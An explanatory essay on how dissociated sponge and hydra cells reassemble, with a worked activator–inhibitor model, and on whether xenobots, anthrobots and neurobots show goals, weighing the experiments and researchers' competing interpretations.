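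Wilson's full account, *Development of Sponges from Dissociated Tissue Cells*, reports that within minutes, amoeba-like cells clumped together and began to take in the cells around them. The clumps merged, stuck to the glass and spread into a thin crust. After about a week in a floating cage in the harbour, the crust had pores, canals and working chambers. In one or two months it grew the skeleton typical of the species, and many of the sponges contained reproductive bodies. Wilson and his assistant grew about 200 sponges this way over two summers. He doesn't say how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown.

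In two other species, *Lissodendoryx carolinensis* and *Stylotella heliophila*, the cells formed clumps that merged but did not develop canals or chambers. Wilson suspected poor conditions, because he had kept these cells in laboratory dishes, where even compact lumps of *Microciona* usually failed to develop. The cells of some relatives of hydra also stop partway. In *A study of the restitution masses formed by the dissociated cells*, separated cells of the marine hydroid *Antennularia* formed tissues but never a complete animal.

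Wilson also mixed red *Microciona* cells with greenish *Lissodendoryx* cells. A few red and green clumps merged at first, but within two days the colours were clearly separate. Biologists later traced such sorting partly to aggregation factors, large complexes of protein and sugar that hold sponge cells together and often bind best to cells of the same species.

Separated cells can clump together without seeking each other out. In the sponge *Halisarca dujardinii*, the first clumps form after 20–30 minutes through random contacts, according to *Expression of Wnt and TGF-Beta Pathway Components during Whole-Body Regeneration*. *Whole-Body Regeneration in Sponges* reports that both collar cells and amoeba-like cells can change into the flat cells of the outer surface. In one freshwater sponge, aggregates need amoeba-like stem cells to rebuild the whole animal, and those cells alone are enough.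 Many species can reassemble, but researchers know little about where the other missing cell types come from. *Divergent dynamics in whole-body regeneration and larval development of sponge Haliclona simulans* (2026) describes a method that works in four kinds of marine sponge.

A sponge is a poor test of whether cells aim to build one whole animal. Wilson pointed out that two sponges growing as crusts can merge and that one can divide, so a sponge has no fixed unit to restore. A hydra is a better test because it normally has one head and one foot.

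### From loose cells to polyps

In *Regeneration of Hydra from Reaggregated Cells* (1972), Gierer, Berking and colleagues broke up hydra by forcing them through a narrow pipette 10 to 20 times. They let the remaining lumps settle, then spun the loose cells together in a centrifuge.

| Time after aggregation | State of the aggregate |
|---|---|
| 0 hours | Cells in apparently random order |
| 6 hours | Smooth lump, with a clear outer layer starting to form around an orange core |
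| 20–30 hours | Hollow ball, with the two cell layers of a hydra's body wall forming |
| 40–48 hours | Tentacle buds, usually scattered irregularly |
| 2.5–3 days | Mouth cones appear, and tentacles gather around them or disappear |
| 5–6 days | Able to eat |
| Several weeks | Several normal polyps |

Gierer and colleagues largely ruled out the possibility that small lumps of intact tissue had survived the pipette and guided the other cells. In one suspension of 70,000 epithelial cells, the cells that form hydra's two layers, only 9%, or about 6,300, were in clusters of five or more. Two days later the aggregate contained 33,000 epithelial cells. These cells had hardly divided, so most must have come from single cells or clusters of two to four.

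All hydra aggregates of 50,000 to 300,000 cells regenerated. At 20,000 cells, between 10% and 50% did, and smaller aggregates only formed hollow balls. Aggregates of more than ten million cells did badly unless they were long and thin. At least 15% of the cells also had to be epithelial. An adult hydra has about 100,000 cells, but an aggregate loses many of its cells as it regenerates. One that started with 145,000 had 51,000 left after 45 hours.

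Most cells keep their type, but hydra's stem cells make new nerve cells. Gierer and colleagues labelled dividing cells with radioactive thymidine, a building block of DNA, just before separating them. The aggregates had no labelled nerve cells after 24 hours, but 16% of their nerve cells were labelled after 48 hours. From this, the team estimated that more than half of all the nerve cells were new.

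The cells also keep some trace of where in the body they came from, even after they are mixed. Gierer and colleagues made separate aggregates from the upper and lower halves of the body column and joined them in threes. Heads always formed where the upper cells were, whether at both ends or in the middle.

### How the two layers sort

According to the differential adhesion hypothesis, cells sort because some types stick together more strongly than others. Let $w_{AA}$, $w_{BB}$ and $w_{AB}$ be the energy needed to separate two A cells, two B cells, or one of each. Replacing two mixed contacts with one A–A and one B–B contact releases

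$$w_{AA} + w_{BB} - 2w_{AB}$$

If the values are 10, 4 and 5, the exchange releases 4 units, so cells that jostle at random tend to end up beside their own type. The B cells also stick to A cells (5) more strongly than to each other (4), so they spread over the A cells and form a layer around them. Oil and water separate for a similar reason. *Hydroidfest 2016*, a meeting report, describes time-lapse images in which hydra's layers separated much like two such liquids.

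Adhesion between cell types can't be the whole explanation. In *Cell Sorting in Hydra vulgaris Arises from Differing Capacities for Epithelialization*, Skokan, Vale and McKinley (2020) used a fine pipette to place single cells on small clumps of ectoderm, hydra's outer layer. The clumps took in cells of every type. Even single ectodermal cells stayed inside for the rest of the experiment, so a cell that normally belongs on the outside can end up on the inside if it arrives alone.

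Skokan and colleagues attribute the difference to how readily cells form a continuous sheet. Ectodermal cells quickly join into a sheet, and most of its surface doesn't stick to other cells. A cell can attach where the sheet has a gap, and the ectoderm then spreads over the cell and closes the gap, as it does when healing a wound. Clumps of endoderm, the inner layer, stay disorganised and sticky all over, so the ectoderm engulfs them too. When the researchers built clumps by hand from single cells, only the ectodermal ones began to form a sheet.

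The two explanations are compatible because forming a sheet changes how cells adhere. In both, the layers reach their normal places without any cell detecting that it is in the wrong layer.

### How a head starts

Mixed cells also have to settle where the heads will be. In 1972 Gierer and Hans Meinhardt proposed an activator and a wider-spreading inhibitor, as in the Turing patterns considered for the planarian's tail. A simple version of their equations is

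$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial t} = \frac{a^2}{h} - a + D_a\nabla^2 a$$

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial t} = a^2 - 2h + D_h\nabla^2 h$$

where $a$ is the activator, $h$ is the inhibitor, and the last term in each equation describes spreading. Everything balances when $a$ and $h$ are both 2 throughout the tissue.

Suppose chance raises $a$ to 2.2 in one small patch. If the extra inhibitor spreads away, $h$ stays near 2. The activator's production is then 2.42 and its breakdown 2.2, so the patch grows into a peak. If the extra inhibitor stayed in the patch, $h$ would rise to 2.42 and production would fall to 2, so the patch would fade. In this version, peaks can grow from tiny fluctuations only if $D_h$ is more than about 12 times $D_a$.

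*Primary pattern formation, organizing regions and regeneration*, from the Max Planck Institute for Biology, explains that larger tissues can have several peaks because the inhibitor fades with distance. Doubling the diameter of a hollow ball quadruples its surface area, leaving room for up to about four times as many heads.

Ulrich Technau and colleagues reported in 2000 that a cluster of only 5–15 epithelial cells can start a head in an aggregate and inhibit other heads from forming up to a millimetre away. Another Max Planck Institute for Biology page, *Beta-catenin and WNT expression in hydra show features expected for the activator*, puts the range of inhibition at about 20 times that of activation. In *Patterning of Heads and Feet during Regeneration of Hydra oligactis Aggregates*, early centres appeared within 24 hours, but not all became heads. Some became single tentacles, and others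 remained patches of head-type cells.

Wnt signalling favours a tail in planarians but a head in hydra, where it fits the role of activator. The inhibitor is harder to identify. Mercker, Kazarnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual inhibition model of pattern formation*, point out that the known candidates either don't spread or are active in the wrong places. Their alternative uses two proteins that block Wnt signalling, Dkk-A and Dkk-C. Wnt and Dkk-A suppress each other, so a small local rise in Wnt reduces Dkk-A, which lets Wnt rise further. Wnt that drifts away makes cells elsewhere produce Dkk-C, which stops them from starting a head. In simulations, small aggregates formed one axis and large ones formed several heads. But the model relies on a slow positional memory whose physical basis is unknown, and nobody has measured how far Wnt spreads in hydra.

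The model also needs a strong initial signal, as real hydra seem to. Mercker and colleagues cite experiments in which regeneration failed or was impaired when researchers removed the head by tightening a hair around the body, which left no open wound.

### Does swelling reveal a missing mouth?

Fresh water constantly enters hydra's cells, and they pump it into the hollow centre of the ball. The ball swells until it bursts, then heals and swells again. Ferenc, Papasaikas and colleagues studied this in balls formed from cut pieces (*Mechanical oscillations orchestrate axial patterning through Wnt activation in Hydra*, 2021). When they added enough sugar to the water to stop the swelling, no ball grew a head, though about half produced a marker of foot tissue. The cells stayed alive for days, and regeneration resumed once the balls were back in ordinary water.

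Stretching keeps the gene *Wnt3* active. When Ferenc and colleagues made cells produce extra *Wnt3*, balls could regenerate without swelling. The number of bursts doesn't seem to matter. In a weaker sugar solution, the balls swelled more slowly and went through fewer cycles before the pattern changed, but they stretched by about the same total amount.

The swelling changes when a mouth forms, because water can then escape at a lower pressure. Swelling could therefore act as an error signal for a missing mouth. The sugar solution makes that signal false, because a ball without a mouth stops stretching, much as it would if it had one, and it doesn't make a head. This is closer to a false thermostat reading than anything in the planarian experiments. The pressure is also a property of the whole ball, not of one cell.

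However, stretching may be only a condition that head formation requires, as a seed requires water, rather than an error signal. Researchers could test this by continuing to stretch a ball that already had a mouth. If stretching is an error signal, another head should start to form, at least where the first head doesn't inhibit it. Even then, the signal would indicate only whether water can escape, not the number of heads or the form of the body, and each cell could respond just to its own stretching.

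Very small influences affect where the head forms. Zhukovsky, Sung and Ott (2025), in *Is Hydra Axis Definition a Fluctuation-Based Process Picking Up External Cues?*, describe balls of hydra tissue in a weak temperature gradient. A difference of 0.6 °C across the ball aligned the body axis with the gradient, but the head was about equally likely to form on the warm or the cold side. At 0.9 °C, heads tended to form on the cold side. The gradient had no effect once the early, large swelling cycles had ended.

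### What a cut piece remembers

Juliano, Cazet and Primack (2022) report in *Mechanisms of Development and Regeneration in Hydra* that a cut piece of hydra can regenerate from about 300 cells. An aggregate needs about 20,000. The cut piece already has its two layers in place and keeps its old axis.

Part of that axis is visible in the muscle fibres, which contain the protein actin and, in the outer layer, run from head to foot. *Canalized Morphogenesis Driven by Inherited Tissue Asymmetries in Hydra Regeneration* distinguishes the line of the axis from its direction, both of which a piece can inherit. Parallel fibres can preserve the line, but a fibre looks much the same from either end, so something else has to mark which end will be the head. Gierer and colleagues cut a body column into ten sections, turned each one round and rejoined them in their original order. The head still formed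 at the section that had been nearest the old head, so the tissue's origin mattered more than the way it faced.

Even a cut piece of Hydra may have to update its positional information before it can rebuild a head. Clara Nuninger, Charisios Tsiairis and colleagues infer this from how cells change identity during regeneration, according to AlphaGalileo's *Hydra rebuilds the body by restoring its internal cellular map* (2026).

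Separating the cells destroys the fibre pattern. Bailles, Serafini and colleagues (*Anisotropic stretch biases the self-organization of actin fibers in multicellular Hydra aggregates*, 2025) tracked how it re-formed in 46 aggregates. They scored alignment from 0 (random) to 1 (perfectly parallel), and the average rose from 0.47 at 16 hours to 0.77 at 115 hours. Live imaging showed small patches of aligned fibres growing and merging, which suggests that neighbouring cells align with each other.

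Stretching can also align the fibres. Bailles and colleagues enclosed aggregates in a gel with a single narrow hole, so that the swelling tissue bulged out through it. Fibres in the neck of the bulge lined up with the hole, typically within about five hours. The tip of the bulge had no *Wnt3* centre, so an existing head there can't have aligned the fibres.

### One animal or regular spacing?

Mercker and colleagues write that cells in aggregates respond to positional cues instead of remembering where they came from. The joined aggregates of upper and lower cells show that some memory survives. But thorough mixing puts cells from every level of many animals side by side, so their memories can't combine into a map of one body. Hydra aggregates therefore pass the test of reaching the same result from a wide range of starting points more convincingly than divided embryos or planarian fragments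 do.

Aggregates of hydra cells often form an abnormal animal first. A large aggregate grows several heads, and a single animal with several heads can eat and reproduce. Bailles and colleagues also moulded aggregates into sausages, whose two ends would suit one head and one foot. Heads tended to form near the tips, but their number rose with the size of the aggregate, just as in round ones. This result is expected if heads form at a preferred spacing, and it is hard to reconcile with a goal of making one animal.

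The heads eventually divide up the tissue and separate, so the cells' goal could be to form normal polyps, however many there are. But the outcome also fits a simpler explanation, that each head organises the tissue around it. Fusing two aggregates just after each had started one head would help to test whether the number of heads depends on spacing or the group corrects towards a single head. If spacing matters, both heads should survive when they are far apart, whereas a group correcting towards one head should lose one of them regardless of the distance.

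Bailles and colleagues suggest that reassembly may be a less unfamiliar problem for hydra cells than it seems, even though hydra never separate into single cells in nature. A hydra embryo is a two-layered ball that swells and pushes out through one side of its shell, and its head forms on that side. The researchers observed one embryo as it hatched, and its actin fibres ran parallel to the bulge, as they did in the aggregates in the gel. Mixed cells that have sorted into a hollow ball may have arrived by accident at a stage from which every hydra that hatches from an egg has to build its body.

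## How are xenobots made, and what do they do?

Unlike reassembled hydra, xenobots have no ordinary form to compare them with. When one crosses a dish or gathers loose cells, we therefore have to ask whether a computer search, the experimenters or possibly the cells selected that outcome.

The word "xenobot" covers two different constructs. The 2020 xenobots followed a computer's design and crawled using heart muscle. The 2021 xenobots were balls of skin that formed without any design and swam using cilia.

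### Designing a body that crawls

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, started with simulated bodies made of two kinds of block, passive ones for skin and contractile ones for heart muscle. A program generated random designs, let each one move for 10 simulated seconds and scored it by how far it ended up from its starting point. It then replaced the poorer designs with randomly altered copies of the better ones. The researchers ran this search 100 times from different random starts and took the best design from each run.

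The first designs could not have worked in a dish. They bounded over dry ground and were completely off the floor 47% of the time, while the real constructs always rested on the bottom. The team therefore added the buoyancy and drag of water to the simulation. They also gave the contractile blocks random timings and no longer let the search tune them. To score well, a design now needed a shape that turned uncoordinated twitches into movement in one direction. The new designs touched the floor 93% of the time.

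The best designs then had to pass two filters. In the first, the researchers changed the timing of the contractions at random and ranked the designs by how well they still moved. The second removed designs that were more than half muscle or that the team could not build, such as those with small gaps, which living tissue pulls closed. Notches at least 100 micrometres wide, about 12% of the body's length, stayed open.

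The researchers built the chosen design by hand. They took frog embryo tissue that would have become heart muscle, placed it between two animal caps and let the three layers heal together for an hour. They later carved the result into shape with fine forceps and a hot wire 13 micrometres thick.

### Testing the design in a dish

Cilia on the skin could have moved the xenobots without any muscle, so the researchers kept the cilia from growing by injecting the embryos with RNA for part of a protein called Notch. Any movement then had to come from the heart tissue. Sam Kriegman told EMBS, a society for biomedical engineers, that this tissue pulses and pushes off the floor of the dish.

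The team made six constructs from a single design and filmed 27 runs of ten minutes each. The constructs tended to move in the direction the simulation predicted. When the researchers turned the same six upside down and filmed another 22 runs, the constructs ended up much closer to where they started. Turning the simulated design over had the same effect.

The comparison shows that the shape and the position of the muscle produced the movement, since beating muscle alone would have worked either way up. It also suggests that the constructs had no goal of covering distance, which was the search program's criterion. An inverted construct had the same cells and muscle, but it did not find another way to travel as far, at least within ten minutes.

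The heart cells contracted at random times in the simulation, but the real cells synchronised their contractions, which helped the constructs move. Heart cells also do this in a frog.

Kriegman and colleagues describe several other behaviours, some of which exist only in simulation:

| Behaviour | In simulation | In living constructs | Source of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Yes | Yes | The program's score for distance |
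| Gathering scattered particles | Yes | Yes | None needed, since it is a side effect of moving |
| Removing a chosen object | Yes | No | A target set by the researchers |
| Carrying an object in a pouch | Yes | No | The program's score for how far the object travelled |
| Colliding, circling each other and separating | Yes | Yes | Probably none, since it follows from collisions |

The pouch began as a hole through the middle of some designs that the program had selected for how far they travelled. The hole helped by reducing drag. The researchers then changed the score to reward carrying. They built a frog-tissue body with a hole, but it had no muscle, so they could not use it to test the pouch.

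### Balls of skin that swim

In *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines*, Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues (2021) made xenobots without muscle or sculpting. They cut the animal cap from a frog embryo and kept it in a weak salt solution. Within about an hour the tissue curls into a bowl and closes into a ball. Cilia appear on about the third day, and the ball soon begins to swim. It lives on the yolk in its cells for 10 to 14 days, then sheds cells and falls apart.

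After being cut along the whole length of the body and halfway through it, these xenobots closed most of the wound within five minutes. Groups of them also swept loose particles into piles. Blackiston and colleagues gave some xenobots a protein that changes colour in light of a particular wavelength, so that researchers could later see which ones had been exposed to that light. The colour change is a memory in the sense that a photograph is one, and the experimenters built it in.

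Nobody designed xenobots to close wounds, so wound closure is a better candidate for a goal of the cells. But embryonic skin also has to close wounds in a frog, and the animal cap closes its own cut edges when it first becomes a ball. Cells beside a gap could close it by responding to the gap, as those in hydra's outer layer seem to.

When an experimenter carves a young, spherical xenobot into a C, it heals within an hour and keeps the new shape for the rest of its life. If its cells had the goal of restoring a sphere, they should have filled in the C. Instead, they close narrow gaps and leave wide ones open, which a local response explains better than a set point for the whole shape does.

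### Making new xenobots from loose cells

Xenobots can pile up loose cells as well as particles. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) placed 12 round xenobots, each made of about 3,000 cells, in a dish 6 cm across with some 60,000 loose cells from other animal caps. Over 20 hours the xenobots pushed some of these cells into piles, and the piled cells stuck together. Piles of at least 50 cells could develop into new swimming balls over about five days. When the researchers left out the xenobots, no new balls formed at any density of loose cells they tried.

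Xenobot reproduction is called "kinematic" because the parents make offspring by moving, whereas other animals and plants do so by growing. Joshua Bongard, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that the xenobots "act like bulldozers".

The experimenters helped a great deal. For each batch, they pooled loose cells from 30 embryos, kept the dish still and switched off the lamp, whose heat would have stirred the water. They then moved the offspring to a clean dish, let them mature for five or six days, and put the 12 largest among fresh cells.

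Even with this help, replication soon stopped. Four of the five trials produced one generation of offspring. The fifth, which had the highest density of loose cells, produced two. The offspring became fewer and smaller with each generation, until they were too small to swim.

To prolong the process, Kriegman and colleagues had a program search for a better shape for the first parents. It simulated nine copies of each shape in a dish and gave the shape the score

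$$f = g + \frac{s}{p}$$

where $g$ is the number of generations produced, $s$ is the size of the largest pile at the end and $p$ is the size a pile needs to become an offspring, which the researchers set at 108 blocks. A shape that produced two generations and then a largest pile of 54 blocks would score 2.5. The fraction matters early in the search, when most shapes produce no offspring, because it rewards those that come closest.

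Of the shapes the team could build, the best was a C with a narrow mouth, which traps loose cells as it moves. Three trials with C-shaped parents produced two, three and four generations, and a fungal infection cut the first short. The average therefore rose from 1.2 generations to 3. The paper reports this as a 250% increase, but 3 is 2.5 times 1.2, so the increase is 150%. Eight trials is a small sample, but a richer supply of cells can't explain the gain, because the C-shaped parents had 61 to 91 loose cells per square millimetre and the most successful round parents had 150.

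C-shaped parents have round offspring, so the computer's design lasted only one generation. However, the design made the first offspring larger, and across the eight trials larger first offspring went with more generations. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann described a self-replicating machine that copies a blueprint of itself. Kriegman and colleagues could find no clear counterpart to such a blueprint in the xenobots.

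The experimenters set the "new task" that Levin describes in a University of Vermont announcement, where he says there was no hint in the frog genome that the cells could work together on it. The experimenters decided what to put in the dish, and their program gave higher scores for further generations. The xenobots had already pushed inert particles into piles, so the pushing does not depend on whether a pile can become an offspring. The loose cells stick together, round up and grow cilia, as animal cap cells do whenever someone brings them into contact.

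Researchers could test whether xenobots do more than push material around by putting living cells on one side of a dish and inert particles of the same size and stickiness on the other. If xenobots gathered more of the cells, or moved on once a pile was large enough to develop, they would be responding in some way to whether the pile could become offspring. If they treated both materials alike, pushing would be enough to explain their behavior.

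Other forms of replication have happened only in simulation. The program found arrangements of walls that helped round xenobots replicate, and body shapes that could replicate in a cluttered dish. In another simulation, replicating xenobots bumped into wires, batteries and lights and sometimes completed a circuit, though only the researchers had the goal of repairing electronics. The number of lights switched on grew with the square of time, but the researchers had to keep supplying loose cells and unfinished circuits.

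### Swimmers from human airway cells

Frog embryos are unusually good at healing and rearranging themselves, so xenobots might have depended on something peculiar to frogs or embryos. Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues made similar constructs, which they called anthrobots, from the airway cells of adult humans (*Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, 2023).

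Each anthrobot starts as a single cell. The cell divides in a gel for two weeks and forms a hollow ball whose cilia face inwards, as they do in an airway. The researchers then dissolve the gel and move the ball to a dish it cannot stick to. Within about a week, the tissue rearranges itself so that the cilia face outwards. The researchers chose these conditions to produce a swimmer, but they did not shape the ball.

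Anthrobots are 30 to 500 micrometres across, and those that swim move at 5 to 50 micrometres per second. The paper gives their lifespan as 45 to 60 days in one place and four to six weeks in another. The team followed 2,281 anthrobots for three weeks, and about half did not move, although most of the ones that stayed still had cilia.

Anthrobots that swim tend to keep to one kind of path. Gumuskaya and colleagues divided their recordings into 30-second periods. An anthrobot that was circling in one period had a 92% chance of circling in the next, and one that was going straight had an 80% chance of continuing straight. For xenobots, the figures were 95% and 67%.

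The position of the cilia seems to explain much of this. In a sample of about 30 anthrobots that travelled, 88% of those that circled had cilia concentrated in one region. About 85% of those that went straight belonged to a group with more evenly distributed cilia and large, irregular bodies. None of the travellers was a small, smooth ball with cilia all over, probably because the cilia on such a ball push in every direction and their forces cancel out. A steady course therefore doesn't show that an anthrobot is trying to get somewhere.

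Anthrobots also unexpectedly helped neurons grow into a gap in damaged nerve tissue. The researchers grew a flat layer of human neurons, scratched a gap in it and laid clumps of fused anthrobots across the gap. In five of ten attempts, the clump stayed attached to both sides for three days. In all five, neurons grew under the clump until they were about as dense as in the undamaged layer, while the rest of the scratch remained much emptier. A piece of agarose, a jelly made from seaweed, did not have this effect, so pressure alone is not enough to cause it.

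The experimenters made the anthrobots fuse by crowding them into a small dish, then placed the clumps across the wound, so the anthrobots did not find the wound or arrange themselves across it. We also don't know whether the cells have to be anthrobots. A clump of ordinary airway cells that had never swum would be a better control than agarose, because it could release the same substances. If neurons grew under that clump too, the repair would have little to do with the anthrobots being swimming bodies.

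### Adding neurons

A xenobot has no nervous system to coordinate its cells. Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks*, added neurons to see whether they would change how the xenobot moved. Animal cap cells become nerve cells if experimenters keep them apart for at least three hours. The team separated cells from about 50 embryos, waited, let them clump together again and put the clumps into a fresh animal cap during the half hour before it closed.

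The clumps grew into neurons with long branches, some of which reached towards the ciliated surface. The neurons were active and contained a protein found at synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other. No two of these "neurobots" had the same wiring.

Fotowat and colleagues filmed 46 neurobots and 48 balls without neurons for half an hour each. The two groups did not differ significantly in average speed or distance travelled. To compare their paths, the researchers counted the separate rhythms in each path. A ball that stays still scores 0, one that swims in a steady circle scores 1 and one that combines several loops scores higher. Neurobots scored higher on average. The researchers gave neither group anything to reach, so the experiment did not test whether neurobots were better at reaching a target.

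Neurons may not be the reason neurobots swam more complex paths. Sham neurobots, which received extra cells that had not become neurons, also had somewhat more complex paths than ordinary balls, though not significantly so. Neurobots with more nerve growth did not have more complex paths, but they tended to have fewer ciliated cells for their size, which could affect swimming without any signal from a neuron.

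The researchers then tested pentylenetetrazole, a drug that causes seizures in animals. It blocks receptors for GABA, a molecule that usually quietens neurons. They filmed 16 neurobots and 16 balls without neurons three times in ordinary solution and once in the drug. In the drug, 14 of the 16 balls without neurons took simpler paths. Most neurobots took more complex paths, but others took simpler ones, and their average complexity did not change significantly. The changes in the two groups differed significantly, and this difference did not appear when the researchers repeated the procedure without the drug.

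The drug's clearest effect was on the balls that had no neurons, so it must also act on other cells. One possible target is the skin's mucus-producing cells, which have GABA receptors. Fotowat and colleagues suggest that neurons might counteract that effect in neurobots, but they also point out that neurobots may respond differently because their surface contains a different mix of cells. The experiment therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Tufts University's *Scientists Create Novel Organism With Primitive Nervous System*, which presents the result as a sign that the new nervous systems were actively shaping behaviour.

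Giving the drug to sham neurobots would help separate the effect of the neurons from that of the extra tissue. A more direct test would be to give the neurons a light-sensitive protein that lets researchers switch them on and off while a neurobot swims. If its path changed each time, the neurons would be influencing the cilia. To test whether the neurons also steer the neurobot towards something, researchers would have to move a possible target, such as a patch of light or food, and see whether the neurobot followed it.

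## Are xenobots new organisms with goals, or ciliated skin?

### The animal cap objection

Developmental biologists have cultured animal caps for decades. According to Pioneer Works' *These Robots Are Self-Replicating. Or Are They?*, the most common complaint about xenobots on social media is that they are just animal caps with a new name.

Critics are right that the basic, unsculpted xenobot is made of ciliated skin. Biologists already knew that skin cells from a frog embryo gather into a ball, as Quanta Magazine pointed out in 2021, and that the cilia on such a ball can move it. Cilia can also move whole embryos. *Mucociliary Wnt signaling promotes cilia biogenesis and beating*, a study of the related frog *Xenopus tropicalis*, describes anaesthetised embryos gliding slowly over a gel on their cilia.

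The cells also specialise much as they would in a tadpole. *Tissue mechanics drives regeneration of a mucociliated epidermis* reports that clumps of frog embryo cells grew a new outer layer, which within 24 hours had ciliated cells arranged much as in an embryo at the same stage. *The histone H4K20 methyltransferase SUV4-20H1/KMT5B is required for multiciliated cell differentiation* uses animal caps as a substitute for embryonic skin. The method in *Revealing non-trivial information structures in aneural biological tissues via functional connectivity* is almost the same as for a basic xenobot, but the researchers flatten the tissue under glass. They call the result an epidermal organoid, a small cultured tissue that resembles skin.

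So the cells did not form a new kind of tissue in the dish, but that doesn't tell us whether they have goals. A regenerating salamander limb is also made of familiar tissues, and biologists still don't know whether anything in it measures how much is missing. The objection that xenobots are just ciliated skin also doesn't apply to carved constructs that combine skin with heart muscle, because an animal cap left alone never develops into one.

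The stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler objects to how people describe xenobots' behavior. In *Xenobots*, a 2021 post on his blog, he argues that a cut xenobot is only aggregating again rather than healing. He also doubts that material collecting around xenobots shows they are working together. In *Dishing on biobots like xenobots & anthrobots vs. organoids* (2024), he adds that their movement seems mostly random and that few laboratories work on them.

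"Aggregating" is probably too weak a word for how xenobots close wounds. According to *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics*, a 2025 review, cells moved towards the cut, its edges contracted, and the xenobot was a sphere again within 15 minutes. This looks like ordinary wound healing and requires no new ability from the cells.

His doubt about cooperation is stronger, because swimmers that bump into particles can leave piles behind even if they ignore each other. Researchers could compare the piles made by a group of xenobots with those in a simulation where the swimmers only collide. If the real piles were larger or grew faster, that would be some evidence of cooperation. His own reason for doubt, that xenobots have no nervous system, is weaker because the cells of a frog embryo coordinate the layout of a whole body before the embryo has any nerves.

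### Four views from one team

The researchers who lead the xenobot work disagree about what they have made. *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, 2022) includes their views in four separate commentaries. Levin defines a xenobot as a proto-organism, while Joshua Bongard defines it as "a particular set of trajectories through frog attractor space". Sam Kriegman treats "xenobot" as another name for a reconfigurable organism, and Douglas Blackiston avoids the word.

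Blackiston had built all of the team's living constructs by then, and he makes the most modest claims about them. He agrees that the simplest ones are animal caps and that other biologists had long ago described their movement. He writes that the cilia and muscle behave like windup toys, and that the team could simulate them because they are so predictable. He does not consider the constructs organisms by any definition. Some press reports credited them with cognition, or claimed that the cells had produced new functions spontaneously. Blackiston responds that "the data do not support these speculations". He also asked the Pioneer Works reporter to avoid the words "think", "goal" and "intelligence".

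He does defend the engineering. In his view, a robot is anything people design that runs by itself and does a job they have set, whatever it is made of. He would keep the name "animal cap" for an unmodified cap and use "biomachine" when someone designs or uses its movement for a purpose. By that standard, the same ball of skin could be an animal cap in one experiment and a biomachine in the next, and the purpose would be the experimenter's.

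Kriegman calls xenobots robots but finds no sign that they steer. Their cells can sense, act and signal to their neighbours, but he knows of no mechanism that links sensing to the movement of the whole xenobot, and he describes that movement as open-loop. Sometimes a xenobot suddenly turns round as if it had made a decision, or keeps returning to an object as if it were interested. Kriegman points out that a bundle of motors in a slightly unstable position does the same when it tips over. He thinks that even the healing fits a model of sticky particles.

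These models show that sense-guided behaviour isn't needed to explain what xenobots have done so far. They don't rule it out, because a xenobot that steered weakly might look much the same on film. But everyone agrees that cilia propel the xenobot, so the burden of proof is on whoever claims that something also guides it.

Bongard describes development as movement through a space of attractors. Frog cells usually end up as a frog, but a change in their surroundings, or a designer's rearrangement, can send them to a different stable form. This description may well help designers, but an attractor is not a goal, since a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl without having one. It isn't even clear that a xenobot's overall shape is an attractor, because one carved into a C stays a C. Either every shape someone can carve has its own attractor, in which case the idea explains almost nothing, or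 the cells don't correct the overall shape.

Levin makes the boldest case. The team made basic xenobots by separating cells from the rest of the embryo, whose signals normally make them form a flat skin, and added nothing to the cells. He argues that without those signals, the cells build a moving proto-organism by default. Natural selection never favoured a functional xenobot, so he asks what else these cells can do that evolution did not prepare them for.

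Levin is right that no ancestor of the frog lived as a xenobot. But selection did favour skin that sticks together, closes its wounds and beats its cilia, and a ball of such skin can swim even though it was never selected to live on its own. Levin grants that known features such as cilia and adhesion proteins can explain what xenobots do after someone has observed it, but he argues that nobody could have predicted it. He invites readers to register predictions about what such cells will do next. That would be a good test of how well biologists understand the cells, but not of whether the cells have goals, because cells can do something nobody predicted without regulating themselves towards a set point.

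Levin and Blackiston disagree about xenobot replication. Levin lists it among the cells' baseline behaviours, while Blackiston calls it a fragile process that requires the investigator to adjust several conditions carefully. Blackiston's description fits the experiments better, because the round xenobots usually produced only one generation. The science journalist John Timmer, whom Pioneer Works quotes, doubts that "replication" is the right word, because the offspring are smaller clusters and not true copies.

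Levin and Bongard disclose that they co-founded a company working on AI-designed biological robots. Still, Levin writes in his commentary that nobody had yet made claims about how much agency xenobots have. Others have since been less careful, and *Wetware network-based AI*, a 2026 review, lists agency and goal-orientation among xenobots' capacities.

### Do xenobots use different genes?

In *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality*, Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025) compared gene activity in seven-day-old basic xenobots and frog embryos of the same age. Of 28,009 transcripts (RNA copies of genes), 1,962 were more than four times as abundant in the xenobots. Raising embryos in the saltier water that xenobots live in changed only six of about 24,500 transcripts, so the water can't explain the difference.

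Using whole embryos for comparison is a bigger problem. The outer layer makes up only about 10% of an embryo, and the rest is muscle, gut and other tissues. A gene that is active only in the outer layer, and equally active there in both groups, would therefore seem about ten times as active in a ball made entirely of that layer.

Pai and colleagues tried to filter out such genes. They used an atlas of gene activity in single embryonic cells to remove the genes of the cells that give rise to skin, which left 1,742 transcripts. They then removed duplicates and transcripts they could not identify, leaving 1,078. Many of these were genes for cilia, so the team also removed every gene that was active in four specialised types of skin cell. That left 795 transcripts, which they matched to 537 human genes.

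But the atlas came from embryos at stage 22, and the embryos in the comparison had reached stage 35. The filter would miss any skin gene that switches on between those stages. Pai and colleagues reply that skin cells have already specialised by stage 22 and that no atlas exists for stage 35. Even so, genes for cilia and their motors were still prominent among the final 537, as expected if the filter had missed some skin genes. Xenobots may also have more ciliated cells. Earlier work by the team found that these cells were more than twice as dense on xenobots as on embryos.

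Comparing xenobots with skin would avoid much of this. *Xenopus embryonic epidermis as a mucociliary cellular ecosystem* (2014) compared particular RNAs in whole embryos, isolated tadpole skin and cultured pieces of ectoderm, so researchers can obtain the samples. If skin from a tadpole of the same age contained just as much of the 537 transcripts, those levels would not be unique to xenobots.

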